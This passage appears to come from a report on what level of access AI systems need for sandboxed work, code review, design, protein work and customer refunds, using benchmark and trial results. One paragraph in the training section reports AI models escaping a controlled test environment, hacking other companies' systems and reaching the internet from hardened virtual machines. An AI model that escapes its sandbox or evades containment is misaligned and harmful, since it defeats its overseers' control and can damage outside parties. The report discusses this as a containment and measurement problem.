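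Web access also makes the scores slightly less reliable. About 5% of GDPval's tasks, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, are set at a time that has now passed, so a model can look up what happened. Some web pages that the tasks depend on will also disappear. A fixed set of files avoids both problems, so evaluators sometimes have their own reasons to prefer a closed sandbox.

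### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Models learn to act as agents partly by practising with tools, and many of those exercises involve looking things up. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms the restriction and adds that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

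OpenAI competes with several other companies to build the best model, so its decision suggests that a stored web is good enough for at least some very valuable work. It made the change for safety, though, and has not said how much the change cost or how much it reduced quality. A stored web also suits training unusually well, because the developer can choose questions whose answers are in the copy, while a client may need something newer, such as this month's teak price. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models.

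A sandbox that its operator believes is closed may also have ways out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked other companies' systems. OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its new containment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. Such escapes also affect measurement, because a model that gets out of its sandbox may achieve a score that it could not have reached inside.

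## Software engineering and code review

Programmers were working on copies of their code long before AI, so much of their job is easy to do in a sandbox. A company keeps its code in a repository, a folder that records every change. A programmer copies the repository, edits the copy and submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can discuss, accept (merge) or reject. A pull request doesn't affect customers until someone merges it, so a bad one from an AI wastes a reviewer's time but does little other harm.

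Most repositories also contain tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves correctly. An agent in a sandbox can run them after every edit to find out, without asking anyone, whether it has broken something, whereas a consultant has no such way to check a market report.

Many companies already require a second programmer to approve every code change. At those companies, restricting an AI to proposing changes adds no extra step, because human programmers' changes need the same approval.

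### The job, stage by stage

| Stage | Lowest sufficient level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading existing code | Read-only | The AI has to find the relevant files itself |
| Writing a change | Text-only for a short change, read-only for one that affects many files | The change is text |
| Testing | Sandbox | The program has to run |
| Reviewing | Text-only if someone supplies the change and the code around it | The comments are text |
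| Merging | Gated | Alters the shared repository |
| Deploying | Gated | Puts the new version on the machines that customers use |
| Running | Read-only to diagnose a fault, gated to repair it | Logs can be read safely, but a repair changes a live system |

These are minimums, and more access often improves the work. A reviewer with a sandbox can run the code to check a suspicion, and few people would want a change its author had never tested. The important boundary is between reviewing and merging, because all the work before merging can be done on a copy of the code.

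### What an AI reviewer does

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found human developers spend 10–15% of their time on code review. The reviewer receives the diff (a list of the lines added and removed) and the surrounding code, and writes comments. Suppose a programmer at the furniture maker rewrites the function that calculates delivery charges. A reviewer might usefully point out that the new version returns nothing for an empty basket, which will crash the checkout page.

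A text-only reviewer receives only the code that the scaffold puts in its prompt. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a reviewer that can also run tools on a copy of the repository that includes the proposed change.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, distinguish two generations of AI code reviewers. The earlier ones commented on the diff, while newer agents look up project context, run development tools and check their findings before commenting. The agents have more access, but they also have more autonomy and usually better models, so comparing the generations doesn't isolate the effect of access.

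### How often developers act on the comments

Cynthia and colleagues examined 54,713 comments that three AI tools had left on pull requests in 341 popular Python repositories.

| Tool | Comments | Marked as resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 89% |

Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it is the best reviewer. About a fifth of its resolved comments concerned documentation, and a developer can fix a misleading sentence in seconds. The other two tools commented mainly on functional defects, meaning code that is missing or does the wrong thing.

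"Resolved" is also an imperfect measure of whether a developer acted on a comment, because it only means that somebody involved in the project marked the discussion as resolved. A developer can mark a comment as resolved to dismiss it, or can fix the problem and forget to mark it. Resolution rates in other studies vary widely. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an earlier company study, reported that developers labelled 73.8% of AI comments as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues cite another study in which 60–70% remained unresolved.

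Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and less likely to resolve long or complicated ones. Replacement code leaves the developer less to do, and the AI can suggest it without permission to edit the repository.

### False alarms

To find out why comments went unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which developers had replied to one. In 67 of them, the developer said the suggestion was wrong, and in 12 more, the code already handled the problem, together about 17% of the sample. In another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

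These figures don't give a false-alarm rate for all comments. Developers replied to only about 7% of the unresolved comments, and nobody knows whether they ignored the rest because the comments were wrong, trivial or unread.

More access would prevent some false alarms but not others. One AI reviewer warned about an input that the program had checked four lines earlier, which it could have seen by reading the file. Another suggested a different way of recording log messages, but the developer had chosen the existing one deliberately. If nobody has written down the reason for a choice, the AI can't find it in any file, so it has to ask or be told.

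### Defects caught

Across the three tools, developers marked about 11,000 comments on functional defects as resolved. If even half of those comments were right, the tools did a substantial amount of useful work. But the count doesn't measure what share of all defects the tools caught, or how many of those they caught would otherwise have reached users, since human reviewers or tests might have found them.

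*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) argues for the stricter standard of whether a review makes the finished program more correct. This requires counting both the errors the review fixes and the new ones it introduces, since AI reviewers sometimes try to fix code that already meets its requirements.

*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested AI code review on 12 past GitHub issues. One model wrote a fix, a model from a different company reviewed it, and the first model decided which comments to accept. Hidden tests checked the fix before and after the review. In the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether the fix passed.

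This is weak evidence against AI review. It comes from only twelve issues, which the models had probably encountered before. A pass/fail test also misses improvements in readability and can't show a benefit when the first attempt already passes. But the result shows that plausible comments don't necessarily make a program more correct.

AI and human reviewers may notice different things. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, summarises a comparison in which AI reviewers wrote many more comments about bugs and maintainability, while humans commented more on overall design. Developers were more likely to resolve comments about bugs, readability and maintainability than those about design. If this pattern holds generally, AI reviewers are better used alongside human reviewers than in place of them. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, which matters when someone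 leaves.

### Effects on review time

Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects that had moved from human review to AI review. In two of the three groups of projects, reviews that an AI agent started or that involved several agents reached a decision faster than reviews by humans alone. However, most combinations of human and AI reviewers showed more signs of poor review quality.

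Both findings depend heavily on how the researchers measured speed and quality. They measured speed in days per thousand lines changed, so a 2,000-line change that takes four days (two days per thousand lines) counts as faster than a 100-line change that takes half a day (five days per thousand lines). Reviews involving agents tended to have larger changes, which may explain some of their apparent speed.

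The quality measure counts warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. Another warning sign is the same reviewer, human or AI, handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has an AI review every pull request will trigger this warning however good the reviews are. The measure does not count defects that reached users.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a company's rollout of AI that helps authors review their own changes before merging. The paper tracks how many defects people later trace to those changes and how often they have to revert them. The company introduced the system gradually and let people opt in early, so these figures can't fully separate the tool's effect from the habits of those who chose it.

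*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with later ones. After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An AI reviewer might take over some of this extra work from human reviewers, and it wouldn't need permission to merge code.

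### Writing code with a bare command line

A command line lets a model search files, edit them and run programs by typing commands. Richer scaffolds add specialised tools for editing, planning or remembering earlier work. On an isolated computer, both give the model the same level of access, because it can use commands to do almost everything the extra tools do. The extra tools may save time and prevent mistakes, but they don't let the model affect anything more in the outside world.

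The Terminal-Bench tests give an idea of what models can do through a command line. One task in the latest version is to rebuild part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, so that it runs at least 5,000 times faster while giving the same answers. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, lists scores on an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

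| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The models' scores are close on the old version but far apart on the new one. Both versions consist of command-line tasks, so the gaps on the new one mostly reflect differences in ability.

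A fair comparison of scaffolds would test the same model in both kinds on the same tasks, but published rankings often change the model and the scaffold together. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) ranks eight model-scaffold combinations on ten tasks from private company code, including billing and tax calculations. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, solved 38.8%, but that figure doesn't show how much Claude Code contributed.

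Some developers of difficult tests consider a simple scaffold sufficient. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, on tasks that last up to 20 hours, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language or training a weather forecasting model. This choice fits Brand and Burnham's suspicion that the 79 tools in APEX-Agents hindered the models, but it doesn't prove that minimal scaffolds work as well as elaborate ones.

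Agents can also do expert programming without the internet. For the FrontierCS 2 benchmark, researchers at Berkeley took the code published with 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. Agents had five hours to write a replacement that outperformed the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The agents didn't have to choose the research problem or build the surrounding software.

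### Would a maintainer merge it?

A project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, may reject code that passes every test. The code may duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave it in another. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, checked only whether the program worked. Models can now score well on tests of that kind with changes that maintainers would reject.

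FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, asks whether a maintainer would merge the change. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, the agent receives a repository and one issue, and works on its own in a container. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how experienced maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The grading combines several methods:

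- Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair doesn't detect the bug.
- Limits on size and location catch changes to unrelated files.
- An AI grader judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

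In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same message, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer treated the mistake as a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines, and its grading puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

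| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost since version 1.1 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

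The share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the 49.1% score, and probably higher, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Cognition sells a coding agent, which gives it a reason to emphasise quality. But its model, SWE-2, lost more than half its score on the new version, so the benchmark doesn't seem to favour Cognition's products.

Broader access, such as a password for the company's live systems, would prevent few of these failures. The agent could have found both the long warning and the repeated bug in the repository. It might benefit from asking the maintainer what a vague request means, but it can do that by ending its turn with a question, which adds one hand-off.

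### What happens to developers' output

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed people down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. A follow-up, METR (2026), compares that trial with a second one that began in August 2025.

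| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR also thinks they probably understate the benefit, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

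Company records suggest larger gains. Suproteem Sarkar's study of the code editor Cursor found that companies using Cursor's agent merged 39% more changes. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents increased pull requests by 23%. They suggest their estimates are relatively low because the study compares whole firms, including employees who never took up the tools. Neither number measures value, since developers can split the same work into more pull requests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also notes that developers who write much more code with AI don't release as much new software.

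Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for less important work that would otherwise take too long to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though the project barely needs one.

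Even the lower estimates may be too high. Participants in the early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

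A better model can increase output with no obvious change in access. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks they most wanted to use AI for, but the study was only a pilot.

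These studies, like the early ChatGPT experiments, don't compare levels of access. The developers worked on ordinary computers and could usually test, merge and deploy the results themselves.

### What needs more than a sandbox

Modern programs depend on packages, which are software that other people have published online. An agent in a closed sandbox can't install new ones, but its operator can install the likely ones in advance or keep an approved collection on the company's own server, which covers most routine work. An agent that needs something else has to ask for it, and a person may take an hour to notice the request. Giving the agent full internet access would avoid the delay, but a malicious package can run code as soon as the agent installs it.

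Some failures happen only in live systems. Suppose the furniture maker's checkout crashes once in every 5,000 orders, when two customers buy the last bench at the same moment. The code may work in a sandbox that handles one made-up order at a time. An agent with read-only access to the live system's logs could see what happened just before each crash and simulate simultaneous orders in the sandbox. This may be enough to find the bug without changing the live system. But logs can contain names, addresses and payment details, so the operator may have to remove these first, and could accidentally remove information the agent needs to find the bug.

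Deployment changes what customers use, so it requires at least gated access, but the gate can be narrow. For example, a tool might let the agent release an approved version to 1% of customers, watch the error rate and restore the previous version if errors rise, without giving it a general login to the company's servers. If a company deploys twice a week, a person can start each release in a few minutes, so text-only or sandboxed AI is almost as useful. If it deploys hundreds of times a day, people can't approve each release without slowing everything down.

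Hand-offs do the most harm in incident response, the work of restoring a failed system, because losses grow with every minute of delay. If an outage costs a shop $200 a minute and the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the wait costs $3,000, even if the AI found the cause in the first minute. Giving the AI a tool that can only restart a service or restore the last working version would avoid most of that loss in many outages. It wouldn't help with an unfamiliar failure that needs a change nobody has built a tool for, such as repairing damaged customer records by hand. The company would then have to choose between waiting for the engineer and giving the AI broad access when a mistake could do the most damage.

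## Design: graphics, engineering drawings and proteins

A logo, a floor plan and a 3D model of a garden bench are all files, and somebody other than the designer usually prints the logo or builds the bench. In principle, an AI with sandbox access could therefore do most paid design work, as long as the isolated computer has suitable software and copies of the client's files.

So far, though, AI has been much worse at design than at the office work in *GDPval*. If that is because the AI lacked software or access, restricting an AI designer means losing a lot of valuable work, but if models just can't draw well enough, broader access won't help.

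### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence comes from giving AI agents projects that professionals have already finished. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it with the data company Scale AI. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. According to the freelancers, the projects cost $143,991 in total and took more than 6,000 hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few large ones raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours.

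Many of the projects involve 3D models, architecture, graphics, animation or video. Others involve audio, data analysis or web apps, so the overall score doesn't measure design alone. The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, teamwork or conversation with a client. They also left out work that people can't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham point out that this tilts the benchmark towards things people can see or hear.

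An agent gets one attempt at each project. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. This standard is fairly high, because the professionals were freelancers who had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and some clients would accept weaker work.

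The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% by completing six projects. Clients would have paid $1,720 for those six, or 1.2% of the total. GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. In a sample of about 400 evaluations, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent between files. Some had several of these faults. Typical failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed between views. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

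By July 2026 the best score had risen to about 16%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's official ranking, later put it at 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

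These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older model. Operating design software is only part of designing something, so these figures don't show how many more freelance projects GPT-6 Astra would complete.

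### Missing software or weak visual skill

Poor tools may explain some of the early failures. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the benchmark's original in-house setups had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. The test computers ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the engineering program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Agents that worked through a command line could also use separate AI models to generate pictures, speech and video. The setup strongly encouraged this, and the resulting videos had the video generator's faults, such as garbled lettering.

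The benchmark's developers have since improved the setup more than once. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July 2026 version. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when needed. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for revision.

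| Model | Time and software | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One hour, little design software | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Much longer, more software | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 hours, over 30 applications, critic | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 hours, over 30 applications, critic | 15.8% |

The model and the tools both changed between the first three rows, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The last two rows are a better comparison because both models used Claude Code with the same applications and time limit. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more per token. Most of the improvement from 8.3% to 15.8% therefore probably came from the better model.

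Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with two interfaces. It completed four projects through a command line and two by operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the richer interface helped. They conclude that the models of the time couldn't take full advantage of a desktop.

The agents could browse the web, except for blocked sites where some of the original deliverables had appeared, so an inability to look things up doesn't explain their failures. Fable 5 failed about five projects in six, even with search, a sandbox and dozens of applications.

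The remaining failures seem to come mostly from weak visual skill. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional. To fix the prongs, the agent had to notice that they looked wrong and reshape them. It had the software to do both, and search results wouldn't have helped.

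Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't show the model. The extra tool concealed the failure, and a client who approved the picture might discover only later that the 3D model was useless.

Even an AI that could design well would face some obstacles. An operator can buy a licence for a Windows program and install it in the sandbox, but a program that runs only on its maker's servers needs a connection and an account. Someone also has to buy fonts and stock photographs in advance or approve each purchase. Clients usually want to see drafts and may ask for changes, such as a warmer colour. They would have to do this whether the AI had text-only or broad access, and passing on a request takes a minute.

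For now, restricting an AI designer to a well-equipped sandbox probably loses little on projects like these, partly because the models produce little value on them so far, and because broad access wouldn't make them draw better. If models become able to complete most of these projects, missing programs and accounts could become the main obstacle.

Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted deliverable would cost about $950 in computing, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost is lower because the developers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. At average prices, an attempt would have to cost less than about $100 to break even, not counting anyone's time. A client could do better by giving the AI only work it does well, such as logos and sound effects.

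Checking design work takes less time than checking office documents. Evaluators in the original study took 11 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, about a tenth of the time experts took to judge one for *GDPval*. They had a professional's version to compare it with, which a real client wouldn't have. Even without one, anyone can see at a glance that a video is eight seconds long, while a wrong number in a spreadsheet may take an hour to find.

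### Designs that software can score

A coding agent can run tests after every edit and keep the changes that work, but there is no equivalent test for a ring or an advertisement. The Center for AI Safety tried to build one using an AI judge, which opened the AI's deliverable and the human's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about as much of the earlier models' work as people did, then tried it on newer models.

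| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as it should have. To catch an error like the false bathroom picture, it would have to open the 3D model and inspect its shape, and AI models are still poor at operating such software. The critic in the July setup probably has the same weakness, though the researchers found that it improved the results. An agent that relies on such a critic may stop revising while the work is still unacceptable to a client.

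Many engineering designs are easier to score. Suppose the furniture maker wants a lighter steel bracket for a folding bench, and specifies the load, the type of steel and the bolt positions. Simulation software can calculate how much a proposed bracket weighs and where it would bend or break. An agent in a sandbox could propose a shape, run the simulation, remove metal where the stress is low and try again. If each simulation takes 30 seconds, the agent can test 2,880 shapes in a day, while an engineer who spent five minutes judging each one would need 240 hours.

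The automatic score replaces an engineer's judgement of whether each new version is better, which could otherwise require thousands of hand-offs. The agent can therefore work from the original specification to a finished drawing without contacting anyone. It doesn't need the internet either, provided the simulation software and the properties of the steel are already on the computer.

The agents that beat published research code on FrontierCS 2 without internet access also had a measurable target, unlike a designer of engagement rings, because a computer can score software by running it.

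A score reflects only the requirements somebody thought to include. If the specification for the bracket covers people sitting down but not rocking from side to side, the agent may save weight by removing the metal that resists rocking. The bracket would then score well in simulation but break in use. Giving the agent broader access would not reliably fix this. An engineer has to spot the missing requirement, or the factory has to build and test a prototype.

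### Proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a designer may want a binder, a new protein that sticks to a chosen target. The finished design is a short text with one letter for each amino acid.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins through reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a model designed binders for the protein IL-7Rα. The model first proposed ways a binder and IL-7Rα might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

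The first laboratory experiment had three stages:

1. GPT-6.2 received the 3D structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small binders for them.
2. Specialised biology models supplied amino acid sequences for those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test.
3. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs and checked whether they bound.

Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 successes for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. IL-17A therefore accounts for more than half of the successes.

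A sandbox is enough for the first stage if someone supplies the target structures as files, and for the second if the operator installs the specialised models. The third stage requires someone to make physical proteins. Broad access might let the AI place the laboratory order itself, but a scientist can send a file of 322 sequences in a few minutes.

In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as treatments, 179 (66%) could still bind. These success rates are probably much higher than in the first experiment because the models started from antibodies that already worked.

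The specialised model RFdiffusion achieved a 19% success rate in its original paper, as 凤凰网 notes. That rate and the 10.9% rate come from separate experiments, so they can't be compared directly, but they show how much design quality affects laboratory costs. If every design had a 10.9% chance of binding, a company would have to test 26 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. At 19%, it would need to test 15. Some targets are much harder than others and would require testing many more designs.

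Software can also score proteins before anybody makes them. MotifBench tests whether a design contains a required piece of structure in the right shape. An unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the binders, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on 3D design. Such scores let an agent discard bad designs inside its sandbox, but they are less trustworthy than a simulation of a steel bracket. In describing earlier work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores make the models more useful in the real world. Some of the new results may also reflect answers memorized during training, according to oaoage.

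Binding is only an early step towards a drug. Scientists still have to test whether the protein is stable, binds to things it shouldn't, has the intended effect and is safe. The design file is worth little until those experiments are done, and even an AI with full access to the company's computer systems would have to wait for them.

Restricting the AI's access adds little delay compared with the time the laboratory work takes. If each round takes three weeks, and a scientist spends ten minutes sending the designs out and giving the results to the AI, connecting the AI directly to the laboratory would save only ten minutes per round. It would save far more in an automated laboratory that ran a new batch every hour, because somebody would otherwise have to be there day and night to pass on the results.

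## Work that requires acting in outside systems

For refunds, bookings, purchases and trades, the product is a change in somebody's records, and any text written along the way is only preparation. Unlike a protein design, which is complete as a file before anyone makes the protein, a refund isn't complete until the customer has the money. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a paper on customer service, describes an agent's output as partly "a sequence of consequential operational actions".

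A text-only model can still write instructions for a person to carry out, which works well when the actions are few and large. If the furniture maker has to pay a $400,000 deposit on a warehouse, an employee can enter the payment in five minutes, and the company would want a person to do it anyway. Refunds are less suited to this because there are many of them and each is worth little. In the earlier invented example, 100 refunds were worth $400, and having employees enter them cost $250. Delay can also make an action useless. A place on Thursday's delivery van may be gone by the time somebody reads the suggestion to book it.

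| Work | Example | Why written instructions are a poor substitute | A possible restriction on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Return $60 to a customer's card | Entering it can take longer than deciding it | A maximum per refund and per day |
| Bookings | Reserve a place on a delivery van | Someone else may take the place | Only bookings with free cancellation |
| Purchases | Reorder screws when stock runs low | There are hundreds of small orders | Approved suppliers and a monthly budget |
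| Trades | Sell euros at a target rate | The rate may move within seconds | A separate account with a fixed balance |
| Account changes | Correct a delivery address | There are many tiny edits | A saved copy of the old record |
| System administration | Restart a crashed server | The shop loses sales until it restarts | Permission to restart but not to delete |
| Live coordination | Rearrange deliveries when a driver is ill | Every reply changes the plan | Changes to today's schedule only |

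### How gated access works

With gated access, the AI can take these actions itself, but only through tools that limit what it can do. A developer writes a small program for one action and decides which arguments, or inputs, the model must supply. A refund tool might take an order number, an amount and a reason. It doesn't take a bank account number, because the money always goes back to the card used for the purchase. A fraudster who fools the model therefore can't use this tool to send the money elsewhere.

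In a standard test of airline customer service, AI agents work through 14 tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists them, including tools for cancelling a reservation, changing its baggage, sending a certificate and transferring the customer to a human. None of the tools lets the agent type its own commands into the airline's database.

An operator can also limit how much money or data an agent can handle. A shop might allow $200 per refund and $5,000 per day, or let the agent open only one customer's record at a time so that nobody can trick it into copying the whole list. Traders can limit their losses by giving an agent a separate account. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a platform on which agents such as ChatGPT and Claude can trade for users. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026),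 the platform has no built-in loss limits, but users can set limits on subaccounts. A user who gives the agent a subaccount holding $500, with no ability to borrow, can lose at most $500.

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, such as suppliers, websites or email addresses. It doesn't have to be complete from the start. The first time a command needs a new internet domain, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for approval or, in its automatic mode, has a second model review the request.

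An agent can leave some actions as drafts, such as an unsent email or a proposed price change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers review the results as pull requests.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that Claude's users can choose, for each kind of action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. Someone might always let Claude read their calendar but approve each invitation before it goes out. Approval takes time and attention, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

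### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells the furniture maker's online shop that a $240 bench arrived with a cracked slat. The shop's agent can look up orders, issue refunds and pass the conversation to an employee. Refunds over $200 need approval.

1. The customer signs in, and the scaffold restricts the lookup tool to that customer's orders.
2. The agent finds the order and sees that the bench arrived nine days ago.
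3. The shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days if a photo shows the damage, so the agent asks for a photo.
4. The customer sends one. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the reason.
5. Ordinary software, not the model, checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the amount is no more than the price paid, and that nobody has already refunded it.
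6. Because $240 is over the limit, the software holds the refund and shows an employee the photo and the policy. The employee approves it.
7. The payment system returns the money, and the agent sends the customer a confirmation number.

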